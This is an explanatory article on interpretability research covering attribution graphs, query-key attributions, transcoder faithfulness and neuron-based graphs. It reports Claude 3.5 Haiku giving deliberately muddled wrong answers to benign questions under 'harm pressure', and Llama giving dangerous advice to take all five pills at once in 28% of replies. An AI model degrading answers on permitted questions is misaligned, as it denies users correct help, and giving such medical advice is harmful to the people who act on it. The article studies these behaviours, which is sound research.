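### Why the model looked at "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has strong arrows from the "Sally" features at the earlier token to the output. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was already in the text, but not why the model picked that word over the others.

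Induction heads perform the missing step by finding the earlier "Aunt" and attending to the token after it. The graph can't show this because the method freezes attention. Older methods could explain induction, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a regression in this case.

A specialist can at least guess the missing step for "Sally", but the missing step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. In one example, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered B, and the graph traced this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers searched further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers had to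 guess how they directed the model's attention.

### Query-key attributions

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. The query and key that an attention head compares are both linear functions of the residual stream, so its score for an earlier position has a simple form:

score = xᵀ · W · y

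where x is the stream at the head's own position, y is the stream at the earlier position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues write x and y as sums of features, plus a constant and an error term, and multiply out. Each pair of features, one from each position, then adds

aᵢ · aⱼ · (fᵢᵀ · W · fⱼ)

to the score, where the a's are the features' activations and the f's are their directions. These terms are the query-key attributions.

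Suppose a feature for "needs a multiple-choice answer" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on "1945", and the head's matrix gives the pair a strength of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for "1945" but nothing to the score for "1776", where the "correct answer" feature is inactive. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so all else being equal, the head gives "1945" about 20 times as much weight as "1776".

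The attributions explain a head's score at each position, but its attention weight there also depends on the scores at every other position. A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the scores of the other words. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative terms, but they have to look for them by hand.

They also need to know which heads carried each arrow. In a graph made with transcoders, two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. The contribution of head *h* to an arrow from *s* to *t* is then

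aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ · Oₕ · Vₕ · vₛ) · attentionₕ

The v's are the two features' directions, the matrices Oₕ and Vₕ describe what the head copies, and the last factor is the weight the head gives to the source's position. The drawback is that the features no longer replace the MLPs, so arrows that pass through an MLP are not linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The researchers also tried features that stand in for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, describes an earlier and more ambitious attempt to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate a real attention layer.

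The new method adds the missing step to the "Sally" graph. The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

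On the World War II question, the attention heads that select the answer always attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on "1945" and strengthening them on another option shifted the model's choice. But the researchers could not trace in depth how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscure the contribution of the question's words.

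In another case, the model's answer was explained almost entirely by which attention heads were involved. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" lead to the answer, and these features differ only slightly, in ways that don't explain the opposite answers. But the arrows from them run through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when the colour clashes. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

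### Wrong answers under harm pressure

*Circuits Updates* (2025) applies query-key attributions to a behaviour Anthropic calls harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Even in the harmful context, the "correct answer" features were more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so a change in which answer the model represents as true does not explain its wrong choices. The attention heads themselves often attended to the wrong option, which rules out the explanation that they select the right answer as usual and a later part of the model reverses the choice.

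The third explanation, that refusal interferes with the heads, fits the evidence best. A feature called "refuse-and-redirect" stood out. It is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select answers, this feature on the query side combines with "harm detection" features on the key side to lower the attention score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Refuse-and-redirect barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, so it seems to reduce the heads' attention to an answer because the answer looks harmful, not because it is correct.

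| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Harmful statement added | 48.1% |
| Same, with refuse-and-redirect suppressed | 93% |
| Same, with harm detection strengthened on the wrong answer | 81% |

Suppressing refuse-and-redirect only in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy just as well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. If harm detection on the right answer makes the heads attend less to that answer, suppressing it there should also restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suspect that several features detect harm, and they found that part of the interaction runs through error terms.

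Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy, and reliably choosing the wrong one would give close to zero. An accuracy of 48.1% therefore suggests muddled attention more than a strategy of answering wrongly. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Features that were not active

A feature can affect an answer by being inactive, but an attribution graph includes only active features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers because other features suppress its "can't answer" features. By default, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph.

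Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing the Jordan prompt with the one about the unknown Michael Batkin and examining every feature active on at least one of the two. Such comparisons work well when a researcher already suspects what to compare. But attribution graphs are attractive partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for, and a prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on.

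Studying the connections between features across all prompts would not be enough. Many of these connections have no real function, and filtering them out by keeping only pairs of features that are active together would also discard every pair in which one feature always keeps the other switched off.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

A feature with a label such as "say during" may promote the word in only some of the contexts where it belongs, which the label doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, perhaps because each one represents a particular kind of context. Features became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder grew larger.

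A general feature can also fail to activate on examples that have their own specific features. If a transcoder has separate features for New York and Los Angeles, its feature for American cities may not activate for those two. A graph for a sentence about New York would then lack the general feature, even if the model treats New York like any other American city.

It is hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, because their graphs may contain different features that do the same job. Merging similar features into supernodes helps, but it takes time, depends on the researcher's judgement and probably loses information. A smaller transcoder would have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues see more promise in features arranged in a hierarchy, so that "American cities" and "New York" could both be active. Several groups have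 proposed sparse autoencoders of this kind, called Matryoshka autoencoders.

### Necessary parts that nobody draws

The default pruning loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, by Ameisen and colleagues' measure. The simplified diagrams that most people see leave out much more, including parts that are necessary but dull. A diagram of how a model adds 36 + 59 may be easier to follow without the features that mark the prompt as maths, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on them.

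Ameisen and colleagues do not score these diagrams, but Birardi and Paulo showed that this is possible. The hand-made Dallas diagram has a replacement score of 0.30, which means that most of the influence on the answer did not come from the prompt through the features in the diagram. Publishing such scores beside a diagram would show readers how much it leaves out.

### Where the trace stops

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that searches files for passwords, but scrambles the letters and capitalization of the request. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active where its reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. These have no incoming arrows, so the trace ends there, and the graph can't show whether the model deciphered the request or reacted to something else about it.

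The transcoder probably failed because the request is so unlike the text it was trained on. This is a serious weakness for studying attacks on models, since attackers often use strange text on purpose. A larger transcoder would make smaller errors, but its features would also be more specific. Even a transcoder that made no errors might compute the MLP outputs differently from the model.

### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

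A graph made of the model's own neurons needs no trained stand-in and has no error nodes. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the construction and labelling of such graphs and tested their system mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Neurons do have a drawback. The MLPs' nonlinear functions remain in the graph, so ordinary gradients can assign too much or too little credit. ADAG therefore uses a form of relevance propagation called RelP. It runs the model forward as usual and changes only the backward pass that assigns credit:

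- It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. Llama's MLPs use a function called SiLU, which turns an input of 1 into 0.73. The slope at that point is 0.93, so multiplying input by slope would give the input credit for more than the whole output. RelP uses the ratio of output to input, 0.73, and the credit matches.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values. If 2 × 3 gives 6, ordinary gradients credit each factor with 6, or 12 in total. Halving gives each factor 3.
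- It blocks gradients through queries and keys, which has the same effect as freezing attention.

ADAG then scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by this modified gradient of the five highest logits. It keeps neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the logits' sum. The graph has no error nodes, but it shares some other gaps with transcoder graphs. It can't show why the model attended to "Sally", and a neuron with an activation of zero always gets a score of zero, even if its inactivity strongly affects the output.

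Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the text around the tokens where it is most active. Arora and colleagues found that this works well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the eight preceding tokens account for less and less of what activates a neuron. ADAG instead records how much each token of the prompt contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the recorded numbers from the description alone.

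For groups that people had already made for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as an expert's did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted its effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The system also found its own groups. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, while zeroing one labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Most groups had little effect when removed alone. Even with automation, the published diagram leaves out all but the 50 strongest arrows.

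Arora and colleagues next studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry, and the model may recommend taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 replies. The researchers then zeroed or doubled the activations of one group of neurons at a time:

| Label of the group | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
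|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two rows are plausible. Thirteen neurons that respond to "pills" steer the model towards caution, and 23 that respond to "ridiculous" steer it away from caution. But the last two labels would lead a reader to expect the opposite of what happened. Removing "medication safety deflection" made harmful advice rarer, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" made it more common. Some interventions also damaged the model's writing more generally. Zeroing the first group raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the advice, but it does not show that another grouping would work less well.

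### Are neurons already legible?

People can read a neuron graph only if they can interpret its neurons, and most researchers had concluded that they can't. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that view. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

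He thinks most other cases have a similarly ordinary explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then starts to detect related things as well during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

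Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they can mean different things. By his preliminary estimate, about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are rough because they depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used different models, tools and criteria.

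Showing that a network doesn't use superposition would not be enough to show that its neurons are legible enough to make good nodes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can respond to several features without any superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two neurons equally, and another raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, yet the features' directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read them separately without interference.

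*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives more direct evidence on neurons by examining what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). The neuron looks incoherent if one considers only what activates it, and an automatic description of when it is active did not mention the name. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, so a neuron with several meanings can still be a good node if it has only one of them on that prompt.

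Sceptics think Cammarata takes the argument too far. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where more information has to share the space. Attention heads read from that stream, so legible neurons alone would not explain where the heads attend.

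Another dispute, over how many neurons matter at once, is easier to measure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They tested sparsity on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

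inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert that is always active untouched. Including its neurons raises the share kept in their own test from 8% to about 18%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

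These numbers suggest that a graph of a few hundred neurons leaves out a great many small contributions, and more in larger models. They don't rule out small neuron graphs, though. In Arora and colleagues' earlier work on the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large share of the influence on one answer, whereas inneratom-ai counted the neurons a model needs to keep nearly all its predictions intact.

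*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the choice of text also matters. Researchers originally studied networks from the inside partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and tests on ordinary text may reveal little about such behaviour. A neuron graph of the scrambled request for a password-stealing macro would have no error nodes, but labels based on ordinary text might not describe what the neurons do on that request.

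## Does the model use the mechanism that an attribution graph shows?

Even an attribution graph without gaps may describe a computation that the model never performs. The arrows are exact only for the local replacement model, in which features take the place of the MLP layers. They apply to the original model only if both models reach the answer in the same way, a property that Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about humans, even though what they find may not hold for people.

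### The same output by another route

Matching outputs is weak evidence that two systems work alike. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and so could make large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

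Olah writes that he underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. If a sparse autoencoder's features are a poor choice, the computation may be hard to follow, but the features still describe the activations correctly. A transcoder's features also describe how a layer turns its input into its output, and that description can be false even when the features are easy to interpret and accurate on ordinary text.

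The mechanism in the graph can differ only so much from the model's, because a transcoder has to reproduce the real MLP output at every layer using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same values in memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But small differences within each layer can still add up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested transcoders against stand-ins built from the model's own neurons. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than some of these stand-ins, but inserting them into the model changed its predictions substantially more than inserting any of the stand-ins did.

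### A feature for something the model never memorised

Olah built a case small enough to show the wrong mechanism directly. The "model" takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. It can do this with two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative ones. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the two expected features per number.

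Olah then made one input appear again and again. This input, p, has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that adds the following to the output:

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and training adjusts λ and b so that the feature responds to p and outputs a copy of it. The ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The absolute value function handles p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised an input that the model had not.

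Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. The memorising feature alone then behaves as follows on the first three numbers:

| Input | True output | Memorising feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

There is no error on p. But lowering the first number lowers all three of the feature's outputs, whereas in the real function each output depends only on its own input. An attribution graph for p would have arrows from all three inputs to each output, and six of those nine arrows would be false.

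The sparsity penalty pushes training towards the memorising solution, which needs only one active feature on p, while the correct solution needs three. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether a memorising feature appeared.

Language models memorise some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. So when a graph contains a feature for a specific passage, neither the feature nor its label shows whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

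### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The outputs on p cannot distinguish the two mechanisms, but small changes to p can. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, with the same λ and b, the two tables are:

| | True function | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
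| Slopes of output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder:

penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the outputs match perfectly.

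Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, so calculating complete Jacobians during training takes too much compute. Olah instead draws a random direction v, compares how a small step in that direction changes the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, and penalises ‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖². Averaged over many directions, this equals the full penalty up to a constant. For example, a step in the first input alone changes the true outputs by (1, 0, 0) and the memorising feature's outputs by (1, 1, 1), a squared distance of 2.

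With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared. The features for the first three numbers were still slightly off, so the repair was not perfect.

A transcoder can also get around a penalty on activation strength. Olah found that it can create features with large weights and very negative biases (constants added to a feature's input). These features are barely active, so the penalty on them is small, but they still change the slopes. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features, such as the tanh penalty used for CLTs, makes this harder. Olah suggests that a further penalty on each feature's contribution to the Jacobian might help.

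A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, activating that concept makes the layer slightly sensitive to the others too. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large effect for the concept and nine small side effects from sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched all ten effects would reproduce interference that researchers want to ignore. Nobody has a rule for how much mismatch to allow.

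Olah asks readers to have low confidence in all of this, and the experiment shows only that the problem can occur and that a remedy works in one toy case. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained their CLTs only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not for mechanistic faithfulness, although it is one of their goals.

### Steps that a CLT can skip

CLTs can also be unfaithful because their features can write to many layers at once. In the Copenhagen analogy that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through about layer 10. The CLT graph goes from Copenhagen features in layer 1 to a Denmark feature in layer 8, without this mutual reinforcement.

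The two graphs imply different results from suppressing the early Denmark features. The later Copenhagen signal should weaken if the reinforcement is real, but not if the CLT graph is correct.

The sparsity penalty favors CLTs that leave out such steps. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, using it to produce the outputs of later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features.

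*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows this in a toy model that computes a logical function and has a known circuit. The CLT turned computations with several steps into sums of one-step computations with the same results. For example, suppose a network has four yes-or-no inputs, *a* to *d*. It first computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and a later layer then computes whether both are true. Both are true for only four of the 16 possible inputs, so a CLT could have early features that detect those four and write the final answer directly. Its graph would then show a lookup table instead of the network's two steps.

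The paper also has preliminary evidence from language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. At least one account must be wrong or incomplete, but without a known circuit we cannot tell which from the disagreement. Per-layer transcoders could also be adding steps that the model does not take.

A CLT that favours short paths might omit an intermediate step, such as "Texas" in the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The absence of "Texas" from a graph would therefore be poor evidence that a model had memorised the answer.

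### Perturbing the model and the stand-in

Since matching outputs is not enough, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether features have the effects that the graphs imply. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model, relative to its starting value. The average Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. This statistic is 1 if both measures rank the pairs of features in exactly the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

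A correlation of 0.72 means influence is a useful guide to which features affect which. But the test ignores the sign of each effect, because influence has no sign. If a feature excited another in the graph but inhibited it in the model, the correlation would be no lower.

A second test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models at one token, then measured how much the activations at each later layer differed from those in an undisturbed run. This gave two vectors per layer, the change predicted by the replacement model and the actual change in the original. They tried random changes, changes along the directions that features read, and changes to earlier features. They consider the last kind closest to what happens when the model runs normally.

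One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes averaged about 0.8, and the normalised mean squared error averaged about 0.4. Predicting no change at all would give an error of 1. These averages would fit a prediction that has the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the actual change. For example, if the actual change is (1, 0) and the predicted change is (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have a length of 1, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, and the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

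The match got much worse in later layers. The predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size could be extremely wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also makes the next layer divide by a larger number, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

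Per-layer transcoders did not solve the problem. In the 18-layer research model, they predicted directions about as accurately as CLTs did. One layer after the change, their error was lower than that of the CLTs, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. So CLTs' ability to skip steps did not make them clearly worse on this test.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the growing errors seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in their case studies. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but could be much improved. They had hoped that training on varied text and matching every layer would keep the mechanisms similar, but they say that neither guarantees this. The measured agreement is weakest over long distances, which is a problem for diagrams meant mainly to show a path through many layers.

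### Effects that the method nearly guarantees

Some of the agreement comes from how the researchers intervene. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so adding its vector at each one during a run could count its effect twice. Its contribution at layer 3 may already be a consequence, in the original model, of its contribution at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

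1. Choose a range of layers.
2. Calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature had a different activation and everything else stayed the same.
3. Fix the MLP outputs at these values and let the original model compute the layers after the range.

They also keep attention at its values from the undisturbed run. As a result, an arrow that leads directly from feature A to feature B is almost certain to pass. The arrow's weight comes from multiplying A's output by the model's frozen connections and measuring the result along B's direction, and the experiment does almost the same calculation. If A contributes 3 to B's input in the graph, removing A in the experiment will take away about 3, or exactly 3 when the range ends at B's layer.

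This does not show that the original model uses B. The transcoder's encoder computes B's activation from the original model's residual stream, and the model's own MLPs might ignore the direction that the encoder reads. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about a chain in which A excites B, B excites C and C promotes a word. They get the effect of A on B "for free", so the real test is whether C and the word respond as expected.

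Fixing the MLP outputs also hides some later effects. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change in layer 1 can alter a feature in layer 3, but the fixed values at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of that feature's effect. Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative that recalculates the features within the range. It captures these effects, but its errors can accumulate from layer to layer, making the intervention less precise.

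The correlation of 0.72 also comes from constrained patching, over a range covering the removed feature's layer and the next two. It therefore mixes pairs that agree almost automatically with pairs that test the graph. A correlation for only the pairs that interact through other features would be more informative.

Changes in the model's answer are better evidence because the original model produces the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes this argument about the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the stand-in misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear. The test uses the transcoder's features but is still partly independent of the transcoder.

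An intervention can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't use the whole mechanism in the graph. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the experiments on rhyme planning with small open models. It reproduced the pattern of steering effects, but no probe found the planned-word features that the original study of Claude describes at the line break. The method of choosing features also affected the conclusion. Attribution found planning features, whereas a search for features with similar decoder vectors found some that act close to where the model writes the word. The paper also warns about measures of success that the injected word can satisfy by itself. If researchers inject "rabbit" and count how often "rabbit" appears, a high count does not show that the model planned a line around it.

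### Strong interventions at the best layer

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they add a feature that was not active, they often use an activation well above its normal level. In the "DAG" example, setting the "say _A" feature to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect. The effect was clear at −5 times, which changes the feature six times as much as setting it to zero would.

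Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because their experiments capture each mechanism incompletely, even when the features do what the graph implies. A correct arrow might also fail a gentler test because parts that were inactive at first compensate for the change, or because, as Mueller points out, removing one of several sufficient causes may have no effect. Even if weak results from removing a feature do not count against a graph, strong results from pushing the feature far outside its usual range are only partial evidence for the graph, because a direction that the model hardly uses could still change the answer if researchers push it hard enough.

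Ameisen and colleagues also usually try ending the intervention at several different layers and report the largest effect. If suppressing a group of features lowered a logit by 0.2, 0.3, 1.5, 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the layer where the intervention ended, they would report 1.5.

Constrained patching requires choosing the layer where the patched range ends, and the graph can help to justify that choice. The "Analytics" features in the "DAG" graph act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. As the range gets longer, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range would hold the later features in place. Ameisen and colleagues vary the end of the range for these features. Comparing the whole curve of effects with a prediction like this is a stricter test than picking the endpoint with the largest effect.

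They describe their validation as very coarse. They usually change several features at once and check only whether the effects go in the right direction, but a graph gives a prediction for each feature at each layer. Changing unrelated features equally strongly is a useful control. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states, random features never produced the target answer.

Another control is to compare features that look alike. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic describes two CLT features that were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for colour codes in programming. When the question asked for the code for green,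 suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick the feature that mattered from ten groups of three to five similar candidates. The score was the rank it gave the right feature, scaled so that 0 is perfect and a random order averages 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457, barely better than chance. The score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the features that each candidate feeds into, and to 0.355 when the words that each candidate promotes were added as well. Neither a sensible label nor activity on the prompt is good evidence that the model used a feature to produce its answer.

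### A known mechanism in GPT-2 small

Comparing a graph with a circuit that researchers found by other means avoids some of these problems. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* made this comparison for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had traced much of this ability in 2023 to MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The task suits transcoders because the MLPs perform so much of the computation.

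Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. It selected the most influential features for each of the ten most likely completions. It then varied the prompt's starting year and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible ending.

Many of the features were relevant, but they did not closely match the known neurons:

| Feature's behaviour | How it differs from a general comparison of years |
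|---|---|
| Promotes years above about 60 | Hardly depends on the starting year, and can promote 62 after 90 |
| Promotes years from about 10 to 30 | Contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14 |
| Promotes years around 11 | Contributes only when the starting year is 11 |
| Promotes years below about 27 | Favours small numbers, which is mostly the wrong direction |
| Promotes even years after odd ones | Has no clear counterpart among the known neurons |

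The feature for even years was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the second half of a contrast. Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

Goodfire concludes that the CLT found relevant structure without the earlier study's laborious experiments, but that the result was less clean. The features that work for only a few starting years look like entries in a lookup table. Enough of them could together reproduce the comparison on every prompt through a different mechanism from the model's, much as Olah's memorising feature reproduced the absolute value of one input.

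The replication is good evidence that a CLT can find features related to a task, but it does not show that the model uses them as the graph suggests. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and suggests that using several prompts might remove irrelevant features. It calculated each feature's direct contribution to the logits in isolation, although features interact in the full model, and it reports no interventions on them. The known circuit is also an imperfect standard, since a later study could remove about half of its edges without loss.

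### Attribution graphs for an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested the method on a very different system, the diffusion model FLUX.1[schnell], which produces an image by removing noise in four steps. It processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for the MLPs in 16 of its layers and built graphs that explain why a particular feature is active at a particular step. These graphs do not explain the whole image.

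The validation graphs for FLUX cover 86 target features, 51 from the image stream and 35 from the text stream. Without any simplification, the values on the arrows into a target should add up to its input, apart from a constant. After pruning, the totals were off by an average of 12% for image features and 9% for text features. These differences show how much the simplification lost, but they do not test whether FLUX uses the mechanism. Error nodes accounted for 30% of the input to the image targets, compared with 46% for features.

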